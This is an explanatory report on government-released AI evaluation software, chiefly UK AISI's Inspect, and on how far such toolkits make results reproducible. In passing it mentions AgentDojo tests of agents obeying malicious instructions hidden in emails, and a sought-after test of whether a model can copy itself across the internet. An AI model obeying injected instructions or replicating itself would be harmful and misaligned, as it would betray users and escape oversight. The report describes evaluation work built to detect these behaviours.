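# Government evaluation toolkits for frontier AI: open-source testing software and the reproducibility of results

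## What is an evaluation toolkit, and which ones have governments released?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and it produces a score or a finding. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, evaluate them before release. Since 2023, several governments have set up public institutes that test the same models from outside the companies, and some of these institutes publish part of the software they use. That published software is an evaluation toolkit, which contains code and often ready-made tests that anyone can download and run on a model of their choice. The best known is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute.

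Open-source software may let outsiders check what an institute reports. If a government body announces that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, a university lab with the same software should in principle be able to test the claim. How fully it can do so depends on which parts of the test the institute has published and on what counts as checking.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it began work in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives UK AISI's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence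 Safety Institute has argued that evaluators should disclose as much as they safely can. All three countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) marks the completion of the network's first joint guidance for outside evaluators.

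### One test, from question to score

A small example in the documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* shows what such software has to do. It adapts the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to examine whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

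The computer version begins with a dataset, which is a table with two main columns. The input column holds the text that the model will receive, and the target column holds the right answer or instructions for marking. In one row, Hannah and Noah enter a patio where a sweater lies in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model is asked where Hannah will look for it. The target is "pantry". Hannah moved the sweater herself, so she has no false belief about where it is, although the question resembles a false-belief test. Only a question about Noah would require the model to keep track of a false belief. Such rows are useful as controls, but a reader who saw only the title "theory of mind" and a percentage could not tell how many rows tested theory of mind.

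The next part is the solver, the code that turns an item into an answer. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and collects the response. The solver in the Sally-Anne example has three steps: it tells the model to reason before answering, calls the model, then asks the model to criticise its own answer and lets it revise. A tester who drops the last step may well get a different score on the same questions. Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and settings to bring out the best a model can do. For harder tests, the solver becomes a scaffold, which is code that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop so that it can work through a long job as an agent.

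To test most commercial models, the tester needs a paid account with the company that hosts the model. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download, the tester needs a computer powerful enough to run it. Inspect supports both, and switching from one company's model to another's takes little more than a new access key and a different model name in the command.

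A scorer then decides whether the answer counts as a success. In the example, a language model judges the answer against the target, because after reasoning and self-criticism the model under test is more likely to write a paragraph than a single word. If it replied only with "pantry", a simple text comparison would be enough. In other tests, code or a person does the marking. Judge models make mistakes, and switching judges can change the score even if the model under test stays the same.

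Inspect records the run in a log, also known as a transcript, which holds the inputs, outputs, settings and verdicts. If the dataset had 100 rows and the judge accepted 83 answers, the published score would be 83 per cent. Everything else would stay in the log, which by default is a file on the tester's own machine.

Many frontier tests let the model run commands, for instance to break into a practice server, so they need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that stops the model's code from doing harm outside it. The Sally-Anne test doesn't need one because the model only writes text. UK AISI keeps Inspect itself outside the sandbox, and Inspect passes in the commands that the model requests.

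An evaluation stack consists of test material, a scaffold, a scorer, a sandbox, access to the model, computers, code that turns logs into statistics, and software that ties these parts together. That software is called the evaluation framework, or harness. It gives the test to the model, runs the exchange, scores it and records it. Inspect is a framework, so installing it provides one part of the stack and a way to connect the others.

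### What surrounds the framework

UK AISI has since described the rest of its stack in the Engineering Playbook, a guide published on 18 June 2026. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes much of the supporting work as "invisible, rarely documented, and developed from scratch" by each team that attempts it. The Playbook divides the infrastructure into five layers, and a team can adopt one without the others.

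- **Evaluate** is the framework, together with the tests that run on it.
- **Isolate** covers the sandboxes. The principle is to match the strength of the containment to the risk of the work.
- **Connect** sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call. It lets an organisation audit those calls and control what they cost.
- **Run** is the platform a researcher works from: the machine, the data, the computing power and a route to a finished application.
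- **Scale** provides supercomputer capacity for hosting and studying the largest models with downloadable weights.

The Evaluate layer comes with code, Inspect and its companion collection Inspect Evals. The Isolate layer comes with open-source sandboxing software, which UK AISI has helped METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that test frontier models, to adopt. UK AISI promises a technical overview and a detailed guide for all five layers, with links to code "where it exists", but its announcement names no software package for Connect, Run or Scale. A team that wants to build those three layers can count on documentation but will probably need to write or find some of the code itself. METR similarly built its own open-source platform for running Inspect evaluations in the cloud.

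The outer layers of a toolkit affect the results when the system being tested is an agent. Standard evaluations cap the computing an agent may use on a task, and UK AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the cap changes the measured capability, including how difficult a task the agent can solve. An outside team that runs the same code with a lower cap may therefore measure a lower capability for the same model.

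### Three meanings of "reproducible"

UK AISI says the Evaluate layer is built to make evaluations reproducible. NIST also uses the word "reproducible" to describe its own test software, Dioptra. People use the word in at least three senses, and a published toolkit helps much more with some than with others.

One is a rerun, in which somebody runs the published test code again and gets new outputs. Anyone with Inspect, the Sally-Anne file and access to a model can do this in an afternoon. The new score may differ from 83 per cent even if nobody has made an error, because language models' answers usually vary by chance and the model behind a commercial service can change. For example, one of the sample commands in Inspect's documentation calls "claude-3-5-sonnet-latest", a label that lets the company choose which version answers. A company can also withdraw a model, and the test code then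 can't be rerun on it.

In replication, which is more demanding, another team tries to reach the same result with the same code or its own. If a second lab wrote new Sally-Anne questions, chose a different judge and again found a score in the low eighties, the finding would no longer depend on one group's prompts. A failed replication is harder to interpret. If the second lab got 65 per cent, the first may have made a mistake, the second may have put less effort into elicitation, or the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The first lab's code helps narrow these possibilities because the second lab can change one part at a time.

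In claim replay, a checker rebuilds the published conclusion from the original stored outputs without running the model. For the imaginary test above, the checker would re-mark the 100 answers in the log and see whether 83 of them deserve to pass. This works even after the model is no longer available. It can also reveal that the judge accepted wrong answers, an error that a rerun with the same judge might repeat. It does not show how the model would do on a second attempt or with better prompts.

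An open framework helps more directly with the rerun than with the other two. It also makes replication take less work. For claim replay, it provides tools for keeping and viewing a record of the test, but the record belongs to whoever ran the test. The same is true of Dioptra, which automatically takes snapshots of the material in an experiment and keeps a history of its inputs. If an institute publishes its entire framework but withholds the logs, outsiders may still be unable to confirm a particular number.

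### The toolkits compared

At least four governments have released software of this kind.

| Toolkit | Maker | Release | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AISI | 10 May 2024 | Building and running tests of AI models |
| Moonshot | Singapore's IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation | 31 May 2024, as an open beta | Testing applications built on language models, and the models themselves |
| Dioptra | NIST (US) | 26 July 2024 | Measuring how attacks degrade an AI system |
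| Inspect Evals | UK AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute | Later in 2024 | Ready-made tests that run on Inspect |
| AI Safety Evaluation Environment | Japan AI Safety Institute | September 2025 | Helping companies check their AI systems against national guidance |

According to Singapore Law Watch, Singapore's authorities introduced AI Verify in 2022, a toolkit that companies use to test traditional AI systems against principles such as safety and fairness. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) describes Inspect as the first AI safety testing platform led by a state-backed body to be released for wider use, which is true only on a fairly narrow reading of "AI safety". Inspect added a focus on what general-purpose models know, how well they reason and how well they act on their own.

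Inspect came with few tests at first. UK AISI later built a collection of them, Inspect Evals, with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had kept their own versions of the same tests in-house, so work was duplicated and there was little peer review. The collection includes agent tests such as SWE-bench, in which a model repairs faults in real software, and Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Tests like these used to take a long time to set up, but Inspect Evals users can start them with a single command.

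Moonshot is meant for a different kind of user, typically a company such as a bank that wants to test its own customer chatbot and has little interest in the limits of the underlying model. The tool comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's government agency for the digital sector, and IMDA's not-for-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. According to IMDA's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024), the agency developed it with firms including IBM, Singtel and Temasek, and even non-technical users should be able to understand the results. Moonshot combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful answers. IMDA later released a "general availability" version that companies can set to run whenever they update their software. Its tests cover four risks: hallucination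 (confident false statements), undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

When NIST released Dioptra, alongside draft guidance under a presidential executive order on AI, its stated use was to measure how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. For example, a user could record how accurately a model classifies images, tamper with the images, and measure again. NIST's *Dioptra* now describes a wider use, covering all the "trustworthy characteristics" of AI, including privacy, fairness and explainability. NIST intends the toolkit for developers, buyers and auditors. Dioptra is not the American equivalent of Inspect, the British toolkit. For its own tests of AI agents, US CAISI has adopted open-source sandbox software from Inspect, with help from UK AISI.

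The Japanese tool puts official guidance into practice. J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026) lists the ten perspectives behind the tool, which range from the control of toxic output to data quality and "verifiability", meaning whether a system can be checked at every stage from training to use. A task force of companies, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft, tried the tool and found plenty to improve. It wanted more ready-made datasets for particular uses, a choice of judge models, and a way to keep test data from leaking into training. The experts it interviewed hoped that firms could one day use their results as evidence of reasonable care. That is a sensible aim for a company, but it has little to do with checking a government's statement about a frontier model. Inspect and Inspect Evals matter most in this group for that purpose.

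### Which of them are still alive

Test frameworks go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their models and the interfaces to them. In April 2026, J-AISI and its task force were planning to draw up a roadmap for Japan's tool and set priorities from fiscal year 2026 onward. NIST lists Dioptra at release 1.1.0 "with on-going improvements and development", which suggests that the project is active but doesn't prove recent work. The index entry for the AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* shows version 0.7.6, still in beta, with the last code change on 3 February 2026. The entry was last refreshed that same day, so any later work would not appear in it, and IMDA's general availability version has a separate codebase.

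Inspect is clearly still under active development. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases in October 2026, ending with version 0.3.287 on 31 October. They include support for recent models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Inspect Evals has grown from dozens of tests in 2024 to more than 200 by June 2026.

Upkeep on this scale can change the result when someone repeats an old test. The release of 6 October corrected two scorers that had awarded full marks whenever the target text was empty after processing. Three days later, another release changed the order in which some tests send text and images to the model. According to its release notes, the baselines of those tests "may shift on rerun". Both changes were improvements, but a tester who installs today's Inspect to repeat last year's evaluation is using somewhat different software and needs to know which version produced the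 original score.

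## Why do public institutes give their evaluation software away?

UK AISI built Inspect for its own tests but says it also meant the framework for outside evaluators. Ministers, the institute's chair and its engineers have not all stressed the same reasons for releasing it.

### The stated reasons

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute when it released Inspect in May 2024, argued in the UK government's announcement that collaboration on safety testing requires a shared and accessible approach. He hoped that other governments' institutes, research organisations and academics would build on Inspect. The government expected the release to allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world".

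When UK AISI released Inspect Cyber, an add-on for tests of hacking ability, it described the problems caused by the lack of a common format. Test writers spent time on set-up code that they should have spent designing the agent's environment. Teams also struggled to understand and extend each other's tests and to reproduce results. A shared format directly addresses the set-up work and the difficulty of building on other teams' tests, but only partly addresses reproducibility.

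Hogarth also described Inspect as "our effort to contribute back", and said the institute had been inspired by three open-source projects, GPT-NeoX, OLMo and Pythia. Their developers publish training data and code as well as finished language models.

Another aim is to make it easier to become an evaluator. UK AISI published the Engineering Playbook in June 2026, after two years of building its testing infrastructure, and said that sharing it "lowers the barrier for others doing the same". A university group that starts with Inspect doesn't have to write its own framework, though it still has to pay for models and computers.

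In *Case Study* (2024), J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect, put more weight on trust. He wrote that policymakers who are sceptical of AI will have more confidence in the institute if independent researchers can review its methods and results. The argument is stronger for methods than for results, because whoever ran the test keeps the logs.

National influence was also a stated motive. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary who cleared Inspect for release, said the decision "cements our position as the world leader in this space". Allaire said openness would make the institute a thought leader and influence the standards that others follow.

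A general British policy underlies all this, though Donelan and Hogarth did not mention it in the announcement. The UK government's *Make new source code open* requires teams that build public services to publish their new code or give a convincing reason for keeping parts of it closed. The government argues that the public has already paid for the code, and that reuse saves other departments from writing it again. The UK government's *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* applies the same default to publicly funded code in general. A team that wants secrecy should identify the likely attacker, what publication would add, and a realistic path to harm. Inspect is a research tool and not a typical public service, but under this policy a team that wants to close its code has to justify doing so.

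### What the institute gets in return

Outsiders improve the software. Allaire counted more than 50 contributors to Inspect in November 2024, including other safety institutes and frontier AI companies. By June 2026 UK AISI put the number above 240. The count treats somebody who corrected one line the same as somebody who wrote a major feature, so it is a poor measure of how much work the institute saved.

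Better evidence comes from a funding application that the maintainers of Inspect Evals posted in 2025 on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. Art O'Cathain, a software engineer at UK AISI, wrote there that bug reports and feature requests from the collection's users had been very useful in guiding work on Inspect itself. Outsiders also write additions that the institute would otherwise have to build or do without. For example, AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists a tool from the AI company Hugging Face for running tests on the company's computers, and an individual developer's plug-in that loads the prices of the models under test.

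According to AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the maintainers of Inspect Evals now accept code changes only from people they have approved in advance. Anyone else can report faults, upload the logs that demonstrate them, and add their own tests to a public register, so the collection still benefits from outside scrutiny.

A common framework also makes it easier to buy tests. In November 2024 UK AISI invited outsiders to build evaluations of autonomous systems, meaning AI agents that complete long tasks without supervision. For example, it wanted a test of whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The institute offered £2,000 for computing costs to each applicant who reached the building stage, and indicated a payment of £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test. At its guide rate of £100 to £200 per hour, that payment covers 15 to 150 hours of work.

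In *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, Black, Arbeid and colleagues required suppliers to build every test in Inspect, with fully automatic scoring and evidence that a model or a person could complete at least one item. The institute also offered to buy or license scaffolds, and asked for them as Inspect solvers so that it could attach them to its existing tests.

A company may give UK AISI access to a new model shortly before release, so the institute designs and reviews its tests beforehand and can run them immediately. A test written in a format other than Inspect's would have to be converted first. Because Inspect is free to download, a supplier anywhere can build a test in that format and fix its faults before the institute sees it.

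Under the same standard, UK AISI takes over maintaining each accepted test and moves it to a private collection. The institute therefore uses public software to obtain tests that it keeps secret. The published terms describe this plan but not how many useful tests the institute received.

### Who has switched to Inspect

Apollo Research is the best-documented example of an organisation switching to Inspect. It had already run tens of thousands of test items on its own framework. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes converting those tests for partners who used different software as "quite painful". After trying Inspect for three months, Apollo decided to retire its own framework and build all new evaluations on Inspect, and it announced the decision in November 2024.

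Apollo adopted the framework partly for compatibility, but the developers had also impressed its staff. They often answered complex questions within hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo also hoped others would follow, because a common framework becomes more useful as more people share tests written for it. Hogarth had wanted this kind of adoption, and Apollo knew what it was giving up.

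UK AISI overstated one detail in its June 2026 account of Apollo's switch to Inspect. It said Apollo switched because of "features which would take us months to build ourselves", specifically secure sandboxes for agents and tools for studying a model's internal workings. But Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to add such features in future, so it chose Inspect partly on a forecast. Some of these features arrived with the tools in AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which Apollo later adopted.

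METR already had its own open-source system, Vivaria, which staff used to run agents and study their behaviour. In *Vivaria*, METR now tells people with new projects to consider Inspect instead and says it is winding down work on new Vivaria features. Its cloud platform for Inspect evaluations, described in *Inspect Hawk*, also handles access to models and stores the results. This investment is stronger evidence of adoption than a testimonial, although METR's scores from before and after the switch may not be directly comparable.

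The United States is the clearest example of another government using Inspect. US CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, adapted AgentDojo, a set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich that check whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email. The institute's version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, lets people run the tests in Inspect. The institute also fixed bugs, and most of the fixes went back into the original AgentDojo.

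NIST says US CAISI's technical staff spent several days on the work and added new attacks, including database theft and automated phishing. The result combines code from a British framework, a Swiss academic project and an American agency, and anyone can look at it. US CAISI also based its version of the hacking test Cybench on the public version in Inspect Evals, according to Michael Schmatz of UK AISI. In its June 2026 announcement, the institute says that "other government institutions" have also adopted Inspect, but it does not name them.

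Most evidence of Inspect's adoption comes from people with an interest in its success. UK AISI supplies the contributor counts, and Apollo and METR have committed their own work to the software. Five of the eight supporting statements in the Manifund application came from UK AISI staff, and the other three from people who had contributed code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, provides an outside count. In late August 2025, it listed 1,281 stars for Inspect on the code-hosting site GitHub, where starring a project is roughly like bookmarking it, and 286 copies made for development. Those numbers indicate interest among programmers, but they don't measure how many organisations rely on Inspect for serious tests.

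The Manifund application also contains evidence against one of the stated benefits, that sharing tests ends duplicated work. The maintainers of Inspect Evals asked users for feedback in September 2025, and six people at UK AISI and two at US CAISI replied in detail. One problem the maintainers identified from user feedback was that users distrusted some of the ready-made tests and ran their own quality checks on them, which wasted time and duplicated effort. Checking a shared test is probably still quicker than writing one from scratch, but the saving is smaller than the announcements suggest.

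### The case against

Nobody seems to have run a sustained public campaign against the release of Inspect. The fullest list of drawbacks comes from Apollo Research, which adopted it anyway. Apollo expected to lose control over basic design decisions and wait longer for new features. It also worried that a general framework would be more complicated than one written for its own needs, and that moving its old tests would take weeks. Its main answer to these concerns was that the Inspect team listened and worked fast. That advantage depends on who is on the team, and Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, which builds extensions for Inspect.

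A free tool with a government behind it may also crowd out alternatives, and useful features could be lost with them. When METR compared Vivaria with Inspect in August 2024, Vivaria had several abilities that Inspect lacked. A researcher could go back to an earlier point in an agent's run, change its settings and continue from there, and a person could approve each action before the agent took it. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024) noted that Inspect would soon support human approval. By that November Apollo was listing an approval mode among Inspect's attractions, so the larger project had added at least part of what Vivaria offered.

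If most evaluators settle on one framework, an error in it may affect all of them, and fewer people will have separate software that could reveal it. UK AISI has itself argued that the science of evaluation benefits when many parties approach a problem from different angles. Evaluators who share a framework can still write their own solvers and scorers, and Inspect's MIT licence permits anyone to copy the code and develop their own version. But a small team with little time will probably accept the defaults.

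The defaults also affect whether the release favours one country's methods. Donelan and Allaire both counted British influence as a benefit, and a critic in another country could quote them to argue that it does. So far there is little sign that other countries are being forced to adopt British methods. Singapore and Japan have their own toolkits, and the Americans added their own attacks to AgentDojo when they connected it to Inspect.

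The European Union may be a harder case. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), published on a European Commission website, suggested that tools like Inspect could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. If regulators came to expect results from Inspect, companies would have a legal reason to adopt choices made in London, and the objection would become much stronger.

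Taxpayers might also ask why they should pay for software that wealthy AI companies can use in their internal testing, under a licence that doesn't require them to share their improvements. Under the government's general policy, the public has already paid for the code, and another download adds almost nothing to the cost. The government also wants companies to test their models more thoroughly, and gave "better safety testing" as one purpose of the release.

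Both replies justify free code more easily than free support. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, who worked under contract to UK AISI, reported that prominent users sometimes needed help within about a day. They did not say whether any of those users were AI companies. If some were, the public would be paying for staff time that the companies could easily afford.

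## How does Inspect turn a test into something others can run?

Apollo, METR and US CAISI could all bring their tests to Inspect because every Inspect test has the same form. Each test is a task that joins a dataset, a solver and a scorer. UK AISI's *Tasks* calls it a recipe for an evaluation. A task is a short Python function, with a one-line label above it that lets Inspect find the task by name. Optional settings include which sandbox to use and how many messages, tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) or dollars the model may use on each item.

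A test author can put tasks in an ordinary Python package. Anyone who installs the package also gets the other software the test needs. For example, the command `inspect eval inspect_evals/gaia` runs GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants that can use tools and browse the web.

The task doesn't have to name an AI company. To get an answer from the model, a solver calls `generate()`, and Inspect translates that call into the format the chosen company's service uses. UK AISI says Inspect has built-in support for more than 20 model providers.

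An agent is another kind of solver, as UK AISI's *Agent Basics* explains. Inspect's built-in agent, `react()`, runs a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it submits an answer. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* makes two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, available as solvers too. A tester can therefore run the same exercise with `react()` and then with a commercial agent without rewriting the dataset or the scorer.

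### A three-question test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can name capital cities. The whole test fits in one file:

```python
from inspect_ai.solver import generate, system_message
from inspect_ai.scorer import match
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
from inspect_ai import Task, task

@task
def capitals():
    return Task(
        dataset=[
            Sample(input="What is the capital of Australia?", target="Canberra"),
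            Sample(input="What is the capital of Canada?", target="Ottawa"),
            Sample(input="What is the capital of Kazakhstan?", target="Astana"),
        ],
        solver=[
            system_message("End your reply with the name of the city."),
            generate(),
        ],
        scorer=match(),
        epochs=2,
    )
```

The system message is an instruction that the model receives before each question. The scorer, `match()`, passes a reply if it ends with the target, and ignores differences in capital letters and spacing. An epoch is one pass over all the items, so with two epochs the model answers every question twice. The tester saves the file as `capitals.py` and types `inspect eval capitals.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna`. Imagine that the model gives these six replies:

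| Target | Reply in epoch 1 | Reply in epoch 2 | Item's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (1) | "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 1 |
| Ottawa | "Ottawa" (1) | "Ottawa, in the province of Ontario" (0) | 0.5 |
| Astana | "Nur-Sultan" (0) | "Nur-Sultan" (0) | 0 |

Nur-Sultan was the official name of Kazakhstan's capital from 2019 to 2022, so the model's answer is out of date. Its second answer about Canada is correct but breaks the instruction, and `match()` marks it incorrect.

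UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains how Inspect turns these marks into a score. By default, Inspect averages the epochs for each item, then averages the items, which gives (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. It reports this accuracy with a standard error, an estimate of how far the score might move if the tester drew different questions of the same kind. The standard deviation of the three item averages is 0.5, and dividing it by the square root of 3 gives a standard error of about 0.29. If Inspect treated the six replies as separate questions, the standard error would fall to about 0.22, although the test would still contain only three questions.

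The tester can choose another rule for combining epochs. With `at_least_1`, an item passes if the model gets it right at least once, and the score rises to 0.67. With `at_least_2`, the model has to be right both times, and the score falls to 0.33. The first rule suits tests of misuse, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, and the second suits tests of an assistant that users want to succeed every time. A published accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the rule, which Inspect records in the log.

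### Swapping the model, the solver and the scorer

When the tester changes only the model and keeps the same questions, instruction and scorer, the two scores show which model did better under those conditions, but the conditions may favour one of them. A model that can name every capital but often adds a remark after the city will score badly under `match()`. Black and colleagues warn test writers that an overly strict response format can make a model look less capable than it is.

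In tests scored by a judge model, Inspect's built-in graders default to the model under test unless the tester names a judge, as UK AISI notes in its tutorial. If a tester runs the same test on an OpenAI model and then on an Anthropic model, each model grades its own answers, and a gap between the scores may come partly from the grading. The tester can remove this difference by naming the same judge in both commands with the option `--model-role grader=`.

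Changing the solver changes what the test measures. If the tester replaced the solver in the capitals test with an agent that can search the web, the agent would probably find "Astana", but its score would measure how well it looks things up. That score could be compared with those of other models using the same agent, but not with the earlier 0.5. An agent's settings matter too. In UK AISI's example of a hacking exercise, the agent gets up to three attempts to answer correctly, and a tester can raise the limit to five from the command line.

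In the capitals file, the instruction to end with the city's name is part of the solver, so anyone who replaces the solver also removes the instruction. The scorer would then mark correct replies wrong because the model hadn't been told the format. Authors can avoid this by putting such steps in Inspect's separate setup stage, which runs regardless of which solver the tester chooses.

Changing the scorer during a run takes a few lines of code, because Inspect has no general command-line option for it. Changing it after a run is easier, because the command `inspect score` applies a new scorer to the answers in the log without running the tested model again. If the tester switches to `includes()`, which looks for the target anywhere in the reply, the longer answer about Ottawa passes and the accuracy becomes 0.67. A judge model might also accept "Nur-Sultan" as an old name for the right city,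 which would raise the accuracy to 1. The six replies are the same in every case, so the differences in accuracy come only from the scorer. A tester who has kept the logs of earlier models can rescore them all and compare the models again.

No scorer is reliable in every case. For example, `includes()` would also pass the reply "Sydney, not Canberra". With a judge model, Inspect leaves an item out of the average if it can't read the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge accepts all the replies about Australia and Canada but returns garbled verdicts on both replies about Kazakhstan. The accuracy would be 2/2, whereas clear "incorrect" verdicts on Kazakhstan would have made it 2/3. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an unreadable answer from the tested model counts as wrong, and only a failure in the marking removes the item. The log gives the number of unscored items, but Inspect counts them after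 combining the epochs. An item with one reply marked correct and one garbled verdict therefore averages 1 and counts as fully scored.

Two people can also run the same file with different settings without realising it. Inspect takes settings from the task, then code that adapts the task, then the user's computer, then the command, with each source overriding the ones before it. It automatically reads a settings file from the current folder or a folder above it. A researcher who set the temperature (which controls how random a model's replies are) to zero for an old project may accidentally apply that value to a new test.

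### What the log records

Inspect writes a log for each task it runs, even if the run fails partway through. The default format is a compressed file about one-eighth the size of the plain-text version, and a viewer in the web browser displays it. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists several hundred fields, which include:

- the task's name, version and arguments, and the identifiers of the items in the dataset
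- the model's name, the settings for generating text, and any other model with a role in the test, such as the judge
- the solver and scorer with their arguments, and the limits on messages, tokens, time and cost
- the versions of software packages, and the commit (the saved version of the test's own code)
- for every item and epoch, the question, the target, the conversation with its tool calls, the final answer, the score, the tokens used, and any error or limit that stopped the model

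The log also records any settings the tester changes during a run. It flags code that the tester had edited but not committed (saved as a new version). According to the field list, the flag shows only that such edits existed, so a reader may be unable to recover the exact code that produced the score. Careful testers therefore commit their code before an important run.

By default, Inspect keeps the raw messages exchanged with the company's service only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. The log still contains the conversation, but someone who suspects that Inspect and the service are mistranslating each other's messages may need the raw messages for every call. The tester has to set Inspect to keep them all before the run starts.

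UK AISI's *Log Files* also describes a shortcut for rerunning a test. The command `inspect log export-config` extracts the settings from a log into a small file, which Inspect can use to start a new run. Researchers can write a similar file for a paper and leave out the model's name, so that readers can apply its settings to a model of their choice. This avoids many copying errors. However, the file format has no field for package versions, so readers still have to look them up in the log and install them.

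People can correct a log after the run. If somebody changes a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old value, along with any name and reason they give. But as UK AISI points out, whoever writes a log controls every field in it, so the file can't by itself prove that the run happened as described. The institute also advises people to rescore only logs they trust, because rescoring runs code specified in the log, and whoever wrote the log could have specified harmful code.

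### What the log cannot fix

A score can change for reasons outside the tester's control, even when the log is complete. The log stores the model's name, but the model itself usually stays on a company's servers. If the company changes the model without changing its name, two logs with identical settings may describe different models. For several providers, Inspect also stores an identifier for each request and response, which the tester can quote when asking the company what happened. This helps only if the company is willing to answer.

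Random sampling also makes a model's answers vary from run to run. To reduce this variation, the tester can set the temperature to zero and, with some providers, fix the seed, the number used to generate random choices. Hosted models may still give different answers with these settings. Repeating each question over more epochs makes the average score steadier, and the number needed depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect.

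An agent that searches the live web may find a page one month that is gone the next, or a new page that contains the answer. The log may show what the agent read, but testers can't use it to restore the web as it was. Black and colleagues advise test writers to simulate such sites or replace them with static copies, which makes the test repeatable but somewhat less realistic.

Software libraries change as well. The sample log in UK AISI's documentation lists versions for only two packages, Inspect and Inspect Evals, but many tests depend on other code. Inspect's scorer for mathematical answers, for example, uses SymPy, a separate open-source library, and an update to SymPy could change whether two expressions count as equal. Test authors can prevent this by specifying exact versions of everything the test needs.

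Finally, the company behind a judge model may retire it. The old verdicts remain in the log, but the retired judge can't mark a new model's answers. The tester can have another judge mark both the old and new answers, which makes the scores comparable again, though the old scores may change. This works well for written answers but may fail for agent tests in which the scorer inspects files in the sandbox, because Inspect normally deletes the sandbox after the task. Inspect can also use several judges and take the most common verdict, which makes a test less dependent on one company's model, but those judges can be retired too.

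### Version labels in Inspect Evals

Tests also change as their maintainers fix faults and replace bad questions. Since 18 February 2026, every task in Inspect Evals has carried a version label such as 3-A. The number refers to comparability, and the letter refers to how users call the task. A new test starts at 1-A.

Under UK AISI's *Task Versioning*, maintainers raise the number in a test's version label when a change could give the same model a different score, such as new questions, a new prompt, or a repair to the scorer. They move to the next letter when a change could break existing commands. For instance, renaming the setting `max_toks` to `max_tokens` would make commands that use the old name fail, but scores would remain comparable. One change can require both updates, so a test may go straight from 1-C to 2-D.

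This happened to MLE-bench, in which agents attempt machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Version 3-A, of 19 February 2026, skipped a competition that was no longer available. Version 4-B, a week later, raised the time limit to six minutes, which could improve scores, and added options for choosing processor power and memory.

UK AISI's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses illustrative figures to show how such a change can mislead. GPT-4o scores 0.909 on version 3 of MLE-bench, and the newer GPT-5 scores 0.955 on version 4. The longer time limit could explain some or all of the difference, which a reader would probably credit to the newer model.

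UK AISI offers two remedies. The tester can run GPT-4o again on version 4, so that both models have the longer time limit. This keeps the improvements to the test, but the tester has to rerun every older model in the comparison, which is impossible for any model that its maker has withdrawn. Alternatively, the tester can install version 3 and run GPT-5 on that. The old results then remain usable, but the test keeps any faults that the maintainers have since corrected. Old versions can also stop working for outside reasons, as with those before 3-A, which include the competition that is no longer available.

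Installing an old version requires searching the code's history. UK AISI's *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* tells users to find the change that introduced 4-B and install the code from just before it. In a sample run on that page, GPT-4o wins a medal in 31.8 per cent of competitions on version 4-B and 18.2 per cent on 3-A. UK AISI attributes the lower scores on 3-A to the shorter time limit. But the percentages represent seven and four medals in 22 competitions, with standard errors of about 10 and 8 percentage points, so chance could easily account for the gap. The page also warns that small differences are probably noise.

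The labels are useful warnings, but two results with the same number in their logs are comparable only if the testers also used the same solver, judge, limits and version of Inspect. The label covers none of these, although UK AISI states in the documentation that a shared number is enough. Comparability also depends on maintainers noticing that a change could affect scores.

The version number can also rise for a task that hasn't changed, because some evaluations contain several tasks that share one number, and a correction to one task raises it for all of them. The version of the whole Inspect Evals package isn't a good substitute either. Under UK AISI's *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, a repair to a scorer counts as a "patch", the smallest kind of release, even though it can change every score on the test.

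### What UK AISI requires of a new test

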